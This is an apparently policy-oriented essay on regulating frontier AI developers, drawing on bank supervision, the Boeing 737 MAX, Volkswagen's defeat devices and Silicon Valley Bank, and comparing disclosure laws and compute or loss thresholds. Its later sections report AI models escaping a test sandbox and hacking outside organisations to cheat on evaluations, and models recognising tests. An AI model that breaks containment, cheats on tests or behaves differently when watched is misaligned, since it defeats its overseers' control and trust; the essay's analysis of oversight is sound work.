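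Supporters answer that poor measurement is a reason to prefer supervision to fixed rules. They are right that a bad threshold written into law is worse than an official who can change what they ask, but discretion is harder to check without an agreed measure. A court will struggle to tell whether a supervisor who blocked a model on a hunch acted reasonably, and no measurement will reveal the mistake if a supervisor lets a dangerous model through. For now, the case for broad rights to information is therefore stronger than the case for broad powers to block models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that early regulation's main job may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks, and access to information would help with that even while officials are still learning what to look for.

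Banks also tend to fail slowly. In the records that Correia and colleagues studied, the typical failing bank deteriorated over about five years, and supervisors were most effective near the end, after losses had appeared. They could then close the bank and sell it to another bank that took over all its deposits. An AI disaster might not follow years of visible losses, and nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it. AI supervisors would have to learn from near misses instead, and would depend on companies to record and report them.

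### Keeping supervisors independent

Regulatory capture is more likely under supervision than under fixed rules. Supervisors get to know the company's staff, and they decide what to pursue and how severely. Most of their work is confidential, so outsiders can't easily see whether they are too lenient.

Wills lists remedies from other industries. An agency can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, keep them out of company offices, and make them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised. It can do more horizontal reviews, share the work among overlapping agencies, and let outsiders review its decisions. It can also hire people with different outlooks and appoint a devil's advocate.

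The New York Fed already uses some of these measures. It limits assignments to five years, and the heads of its teams at the largest firms have typically stayed only about 2.3 years. Team members spent about 90 percent of their hours at the firms in the decade before 2014 but only about 55 percent that year, as the New York Fed moved them back to its own offices. It wanted them to share more information and be more independent, and by then they could access the firms' systems remotely.

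The drawback of rotation is that a supervisor who moves takes away years of tacit knowledge about the company. The savings and loan episode suggests that this loss may be tolerable. In early 1986, 250 officials from other districts arrived for six weeks of intensive examinations. They had no special knowledge of the lenders, yet the extra growth in risky investments stopped. Kandrac and Schlusche think that officials who knew the lenders might have achieved more. A newcomer can also recognise risky property loans much more easily than a subtle weakness in a model's safeguards, so the loss of knowledge would probably matter more in AI.

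The evidence on keeping supervisors at a distance is less encouraging. Hirtle and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed, and Berger and colleagues found supervisors most accurate just after an on-site inspection. Both results are inconclusive, because a closed office may mean less supervision of every kind, and remote access was much worse in the 1990s. But an agency that moves its staff out of a developer's offices should make sure they keep the same access to the developer's systems and people.

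Overlapping agencies seem to help, as long as the company can't choose between them. Because federal and state examiners alternated, some banks were judged more strictly than they would otherwise have been. But Hirtle and colleagues also cite research showing that banks that changed supervisor by switching between state and national charters typically got a better rating from the new one. If AI developers could pick their supervisor, they would have the same advantage that Gujarat's factories had when they picked their auditors.

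Horizontal reviews fill gaps in knowledge and may also protect against capture. A Federal Reserve committee approves the ratings of all the largest firms, usually at the same time, so a team that has been lenient with its own firm has to defend its rating alongside the others. None of these studies measures whether that works, and none tests waiting periods or devil's advocates. A waiting period would deter some of the engineers an AI supervisor most needs, because for several years after leaving they could not work for the frontier developers they had supervised.

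## Investigated failures: the Boeing 737 MAX, Volkswagen and Silicon Valley Bank

Statistical studies of bank supervision estimate how much difference supervisors make on average, but they reveal little about how a particular regulator missed a danger. Official investigators can often find this out because they can demand internal emails and question the people who wrote them. Three American cases involved different failures. The aviation regulator lacked knowledge about the Boeing 737 MAX that was scattered among documents and offices. Volkswagen misled the environmental regulator even though the regulator's measurements were accurate. The Federal Reserve knew of serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't act forcefully or soon enough.

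### Boeing: knowledge that nobody put together

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) because the aircraft's new, larger engines changed how it handled. On both flights a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. The sensor measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

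The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, after Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's qualified employees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets its rules. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. The FAA is supposed to assess new or safety-critical designs itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

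The FAA office that oversaw this work had 45 people, compared with about 1,500 in Boeing's certification unit, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

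Even so, the specialists held that extensive delegation doesn't make aircraft unsafe if the regulator stays involved. The FAA had at first kept responsibility for approving the main safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one of them and handed approval to Boeing's unit. The next month it rejected another because some information needed correcting, and let Boeing's unit approve the corrected version. The FAA therefore gave up its last detailed review of MCAS just before certification.

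By then MCAS had changed a great deal. It was originally designed to work only at high speed and to move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe these changes. The description of MCAS was also split among several documents, many of them revisions of papers for an older 737. The FAA received a summary of the analysis of what might go wrong, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

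Different FAA offices also knew different things. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version working on test flights. Both accounts can be true, since the people who watched the test flights weren't necessarily those who decided what pilots needed to know.

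The certification procedure didn't require anyone to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. Boeing had applied to certify the 737 MAX as a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967, so it had to examine only the parts that had changed and the areas they affected. The specialists concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, even the programme's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The FAA therefore could not have gained a full understanding of the system just by questioning the person in charge.

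Some Boeing employees had safety information that the FAA lacked. In a simulator test in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had designed the system assuming that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2016, one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA raised concerns within the company about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not tell the agency. No rule required Boeing to pass on the test result, and under its procedures the representatives were to try to settle such questions within the company first. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

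Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Employees at the meeting planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. Boeing replied in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee's staff accept that MCAS was technically part of speed trim and that Boeing provided information about it, but they object that the description drew attention away from what MCAS could do.

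The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, also blame regulatory capture. Their best evidence is that FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing in disputes about the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The experts knew about those problems, but they never had a full description of MCAS to judge. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that if they had, they would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

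The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. Boeing redesigned the MCAS software to use both sensors, and the FAA set up a board of independent experts to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The law also gave the FAA the power to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

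An AI regulator could easily end up in the FAA's position. New York will receive summaries of developers' risk assessments, and a summary can omit the most important assumption, as Boeing's did. A developer may also change a model or its safeguards after assessing them, so a regulator needs to know about changes as well as results. If one official reads about a model's cyber capabilities and another reads about its use inside the company, someone has to consider the two together.

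### Volkswagen: accurate measurements that misled

In the American emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the car's speed, its steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The first allegations covered about 482,000 cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015).

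The auditors in Gujarat had reported false readings, which a second visit could expose. The laboratory's readings of Volkswagen's cars were correct, so repeating the test would only have made officials more confident. They had wrongly assumed that a car behaved the same way on rollers as on a road.

Outside researchers found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads, and expected good results that it could show to European regulators. Engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them around California. The results, published in 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. A BMW generally stayed within the limit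 on the road, so neither the instruments nor ordinary driving could explain the Volkswagens' results.

The researchers could show that something was wrong but not why. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. The California regulator tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The two agencies announced the violation that month in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. An outside measurement revealed the problem, but the regulators got the local knowledge that explained it only because they could keep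 cars off the market.

Federal rules already required manufacturers to disclose any software that weakened a car's emissions controls, but this was not enough, because Volkswagen left the software out of its disclosures. For years nobody compared the cars' emissions in the test with their emissions on the road, so the company had little reason to fear discovery.

Within days of the announcement, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such software, as reported in Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). These could include driving patterns that differed from those in the standard test, which made it harder to program a car to recognise them.

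AI models that recognise tests create a similar problem, except that a model may learn to recognise them without any engineer intending it. Threatening to withhold approval made Volkswagen explain itself because people there knew the answer. An AI developer under the same threat might not know the answer, so its regulator would depend more on comparing test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

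### Silicon Valley Bank: weaknesses that supervisors had already found

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money as soon as the bank seemed to be in trouble. They withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

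A bank supervisor could readily understand all of this. In a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". The bank's leaders had failed to manage basic risks from interest rates and sudden withdrawals, and its board had failed to hold them to account.

Supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses. In November 2021 they told the bank that it was managing the risk of withdrawals badly, and in the summer of 2022 they lowered their rating of its management. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noted problems with how it handled interest-rate risk, but they did not formally demand that it fix them until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

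Lack of knowledge was still part of the failure. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. They had identified separate faults but did not have a good sense of how quickly those faults could combine to destroy the bank. But the review also found that supervisors did too little about the vulnerabilities they had identified, a problem that more reports from the bank would not have fixed.

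The delay was not unusual, since the largest firms in the New York district also took well over a year, on average, to resolve an ordinary demand. But Silicon Valley Bank failed about 16 months after the warning about withdrawals, so the pace supervisors considered normal was too slow for a bank in this much danger.

The reasons supervisors didn't push harder are more disputed. Barr's review partly blames a shift in policy that lowered standards and made supervision less assertive. Some staff described pressure to collect more evidence before they criticised a bank. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls these the review's most interesting conclusions but also its "most nebulous". American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objects to the review blaming the 2018 easing of rules for medium-sized banks, and itself puts more weight on inflation and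 the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises.

The Federal Reserve was also investigating itself, since it had been the bank's primary federal supervisor. Its criticism of its own staff is more believable for that reason, because an agency has little reason to invent its own failings. Its explanation of those failings deserves more caution, because Barr took office only in July 2022 and the policy shift he criticised had begun under his predecessor.

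The Federal Reserve signalled stricter rules for medium-sized banks and changes to their supervision, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. Barr wanted supervisors to act faster and more forcefully. In November 2025, under another vice chair, the Federal Reserve told examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. Both responses address problems in the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, because supervisors had been slow and had spent much of their time on faults that mattered less than the bank's bonds.

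The case gives AI regulators a reason to decide in advance what will happen if a developer leaves a serious weakness unrepaired. For example, a rule might bar a developer from giving a model wider access to the company's internal systems while a known flaw in the monitoring software remains open. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors needed a reason to escalate, but under this rule the restriction would apply unless officials had a reason to grant an exception. The drawback is that some findings will be wrong or trivial, and an automatic restriction would then hold up harmless work.

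### What case reports can and cannot establish

A single well-documented case can disprove a general assumption. The Volkswagen case disproved the assumption that an accurate test result guarantees good behaviour outside the test. The 737 MAX case shows that a regulator can retain responsibility for a safety analysis for most of a project and still not understand the system it covers.

But official inquiries usually follow disasters, so they can't show how often the same arrangement works. In 2018 four American aircraft manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to data cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Heavy delegation was normal during a very safe period, so finding it in the 737 MAX's certification doesn't show that it makes crashes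 more likely.

The good record doesn't show that delegation is safe, either. Many of the aircraft flying in those years had been approved under earlier arrangements, and safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. To measure the effect of delegation, researchers would need to compare similar aircraft approved with different amounts of it, and there are probably too few new airliner designs to do so.

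Hindsight also makes the important warnings easier to pick out. The committee received about 600,000 pages of records, and its staff knew to search them for MCAS. In December 2015, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing had asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After two crashes, that looks like the most important question anyone asked, but at the time it was one of a great many about an aircraft with dozens of certification plans, and most of the others presumably led to nothing. Bank supervisors likewise sent the largest New York firms hundreds of demands a year in the early 2010s, and none of those firms failed in that time. An official reading the warnings about Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 could not have known that this bank would fail.

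Warnings written before a failure are a better guide to what a regulator could have known. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing the agency's staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. They argued that audits after approval were unlikely to catch unsafe designs. The unions had identified a real weakness in the FAA's oversight but gave no sign of knowing which system on which aircraft would cause a disaster.

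The EPA had a more specific warning, because in 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled with the government over software that let emissions rise on the highway while the engines passed the official test. The agency later used portable instruments to check trucks on the road, but it still relied mainly on laboratory tests for cars. MCAS looks easier to spot in hindsight than it was, but Volkswagen's deception was fairly easy to detect even at the time. A few engineers detected it with portable instruments, and the EPA already knew that other manufacturers had cheated in the same way.

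## What disclosure laws and published figures tell regulators about AI developers

California, New York and the European Union now require frontier AI developers to report their models' risks, but officials often receive only a summary, as the FAA did from Boeing.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 has two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It must publish basic facts about each such model by the day of release and report critical safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer whose yearly revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it uses outside assessors, protects the weights of unreleased models, and manages the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company. It must summarise its risk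 assessments whenever it releases a model. Its confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use are normally due every three months, but under the text that AGORA reproduces, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the laws as of January 2026 and found that New York's duties on frameworks and internal use were nearly identical to California's. The EU's AI Act sets general duties for the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act.

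| | California | New York | EU, under the code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Publish it and review it yearly | Publish it and review it yearly | Give it to the AI Office |
| Released models | Publish a report by release | Publish a report by release | Give the AI Office a detailed report, with evaluation results |
| Internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Mainly the framework |
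| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm, including for unreleased models |
| Registration | None | Developers register every two years | Developers notify the Commission of their most advanced models |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle risk | No provision in the act | General EU directive |

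The AI Office gets more detail than California and New York about a model on the market, but for a model that stays inside the company, it mainly gets a general description of the company's procedures. The two states ask about internal use more directly, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither receives the underlying test data or can check that a summary reflects what happened.

California's legislators considered requiring independent audits starting in 2030 but dropped the idea to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). California relies on penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements. These penalties should deter lies better than they deter omissions.

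The reports can also go out of date quickly. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then trains it further on the company's code every day in February and connects it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do much more. But the company's own framework defines which changes are large enough to disclose, and staff may have treated each step as minor. Signatories to the EU's code must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools, but they also decide whether a change is material.

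### An incident that California's law missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype it did not intend to release. The test environment should have had no internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a server, reached the internet, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get information that would help them cheat on the test, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

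SB 53 did not cover the break-in, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under the law, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The models' escape from a hacking test might have met those conditions, though a company's lawyers could easily have argued that it didn't.

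Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese news site IT之家. He also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures, so his statement is weak evidence about how much compute OpenAI's models used.

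In August OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests and broken into three outside organisations. Monitoring would help the companies notice such conduct sooner, but the state would learn of it only if they also had to report it. California would therefore need to widen its definition of an incident too.

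There is little public evidence yet of what California's officials have learned from the law. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from public-records requests, and the state doesn't have to start producing yearly, anonymised incident reports until January 2027. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still treated basic questions as the state's to decide, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They called the law a critical first step and urged California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to increase the number of people who can evaluate models.

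### Models that officials do not know about

Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it was the victim, but most internal use of a model has no outside victim or witness. Regulators can learn about a released model from user complaints, independent research and press coverage, regardless of what its developer discloses. They get none of these signals about a model used only internally.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem this creates. A regulator normally establishes that its rules apply, then demands information, then judges whether the company has complied. For an internal model, the facts needed to show that the rules apply include its training compute, its capabilities and what the company uses it for. But the regulator may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the rules apply.

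The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would have to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the company. A developer could break the law for years by keeping quiet about a powerful model that it used only in-house.

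New York's registration rule solves part of this problem. A large developer must file a statement with the state's new AI office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. This will give officials a list of companies to question, which California lacks. The list will add little about OpenAI or Anthropic, which are already well known as frontier developers, but it could reveal a large company that uses a frontier model internally and has never released one. However, the list will name developers, not their internal models, and a developer with no frontier model in the state may not have to register.

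Even a well-known developer can have important models that outsiders haven't heard of. The public learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, because the company chose to publish charts that included them. The charts appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a December post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California officials may have read about some of these models earlier in a confidential summary, but only if the models were above the compute threshold and Anthropic had assessed the risk of using them.

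Both states expect a large developer to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper suggest rules that would apply once the company relied on the model for consequential work or gave it access to sensitive systems. Rules could also apply once the total computing power spent running the model passed a set amount. A rule based on the model's work would follow the danger more closely, but officials would have to take the company's word about that work. They could check computing power more easily, although a heavily used model isn't necessarily dangerous. If developers had to register a model when it met either condition, officials would at least know that it existed.

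Employees can also tell officials about a model or a problem that their company hasn't mentioned. California protects staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation. These protections may not help an engineer who happens to find a problem but has no responsibility for risk. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

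A whistleblower can pass on information that no form covers, such as a team's private doubts about a test. But employees have to recognise a problem, realise it matters legally and put their careers at risk by reporting it. Officials who hear from one worried employee also need to judge whether the problem is unusual, and they learn very little from the laws about how companies normally use their internal models.

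### What companies disclose by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from their training data to the effects of the finished model. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100. The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers had since changed some indicators and added companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute, and how people use their main models.

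The index measures openness, not safety, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are less dangerous than xAI's. It also can't show whether a disclosure is complete. Regulators can best use it as a list of subjects on which companies won't volunteer information. One of these is training compute, which several laws depend on.

Anthropic has started to publish figures about its internal use of AI. Since August 2026, its model Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work and taken some part in more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic also examined more than 30,000 AI agents working at the same time. Its monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of their more than one billion decisions. In one week of July, Anthropic used 6 percent of its computing power for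 AI research and development on safety work.

These figures cover subjects that regulators know little about, but outsiders can't easily interpret them. One in 47,000 amounts to more than 21,000 blocked decisions. If the rate halved next year, the agents might be behaving better or the software might be missing more. The 6 percent depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, and a rival could report 12 percent by counting more generously. A regulator could make such figures comparable by writing the definitions itself and choosing which week to measure only after that week had ended.

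### Which models a compute threshold misses

Training compute appeals to regulators because it lets them compare all developers on one scale, and because a company can estimate it before training begins. But companies usually keep the figure secret, and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ was about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That implies about 10²⁷ operations, more than ten times what most Claude models released that year used.

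Whether a law misses these models depends on what computing power it counts. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good results on tasks, can take a great deal of computing power. Because California counts it, a company can't avoid the law by keeping the first run small and doing most of the training afterwards. New York uses the same threshold and probably counts the same way, since its act follows California's wording closely. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. It also counts computing power used to generate training data, and the Commission can add models below the threshold because of what they can do.

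If Anthropic's figures include all the compute that California counts, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53. The figures may leave some out, because 机器之心 describes them as the compute for a single training run. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, and have to publish a framework, if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But it would have to report on new releases, incidents and internal risks only for its frontier models, so California could regulate Anthropic without receiving these reports for most of the models it released that year. The EU's rules would cover any of those models that used more than 10²⁵ operations.

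OpenAI's models present the same problem as Anthropic's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less computing power in its first stage of training than GPT-4.5 had. Chips were scarce, and researchers had found more efficient ways to improve performance. A newer, more capable model can therefore rank lower on the part of training that outsiders watch most closely. GPT-5 may still be above California's threshold, which also counts the later stages of training.

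A fixed threshold also covers fewer dangerous models as methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. McCandlish said that better algorithms account for much of the recent progress, and that AI may speed up progress further by doing more of the research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. The recommendation is more credible because McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which he believes train less efficiently. But a company that already has to meet the EU's lower threshold gives up less by supporting one in America.

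By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered, which is easier to do from the developer's revenue than from its training compute.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different way to compare developers. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen before:

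L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The loss L can also be expressed as perplexity, which is e raised to the power L and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.5). OpenAI started to solve important open problems in mathematics when it began using a model with a loss of about 0.76 (2.1). Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone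 in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Loss falls when a developer finds a better pretraining algorithm, so it reflects progress that compute figures don't capture. It should also stay informative for longer than most tests, which become useless once every leading model gets nearly full marks.

Comparing losses between companies is difficult, partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, with values of −ln p that add up to 180 for each. If one model splits the passage into 200 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the other splits it into 240, its loss is 0.75. The second looks much better, even though its predictions are no more accurate. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would give both models 0.18. The same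 problem may affect OpenAI's chart, because GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and can greatly improve a model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
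|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki had himself acknowledged that loss does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and Kaplan's figures show that this omission is large enough to put models in the wrong order.

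The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses a statistical method called item response theory to put models and tests on one scale. This makes it possible to compare models that have not taken all the same tests. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B help to show how hard A and C are. The scores still depend on which tests are included, and Anthropic chose those for its version.

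A difference of 12 points is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the units of AI capability measures, unlike degrees of temperature, are never constant in size. An increase from 127 to 137 may be a bigger or smaller improvement than one from 137 to 147. The scores can support Kaplan's point that o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 overall, but a regulator can't use them to determine how much more dangerous it was.

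### When companies have a reason to manage the figures

OpenAI tracked pretraining loss for years because it helped researchers build better models, which gave them good reason to measure it honestly. If regulators based a limit on loss, the company would have a reason to keep loss high. It could leave some code out of the training data, which would make the model worse at predicting code but do less damage to its other abilities. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the computing power it saved for reinforcement learning.

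Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase high scores or pursue goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's automated tests give his warning some support. Across four recent models, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with more pretraining seemed to behave better. But Kaplan notes that this evidence is getting harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested.

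Other measures have the same weakness. A developer could stay below California's compute threshold by training a small model on answers from a much larger one, because the law doesn't expressly count the computing power used to produce those answers. If a high capability score brought restrictions, a developer could leave out the tests its model did best on.

Regulators can make this harder by comparing several measures. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss hardly changed while the capability score rose by 22 points, which suggests that most of the improvement came after pretraining. An official who saw only one of those figures would have missed this. Kaplan would combine capability tests with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors stationed in the company. He would also make developers wait before using a new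 frontier model internally to build its successor.

A regulator could also take some of the measurements itself. It could keep a collection of unpublished text, have a trusted evaluator run every developer's pretrained models on it, and divide the results by the number of characters. No developer could make that comparison alone, because it lacks access to its rivals' pretrained models. The evaluator would need access to the pretrained versions of models, which companies often don't sell, and would have to keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it. Developers would also have to declare every model they had, or they could leave their best one out of the test.

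## What government testing of AI models shows

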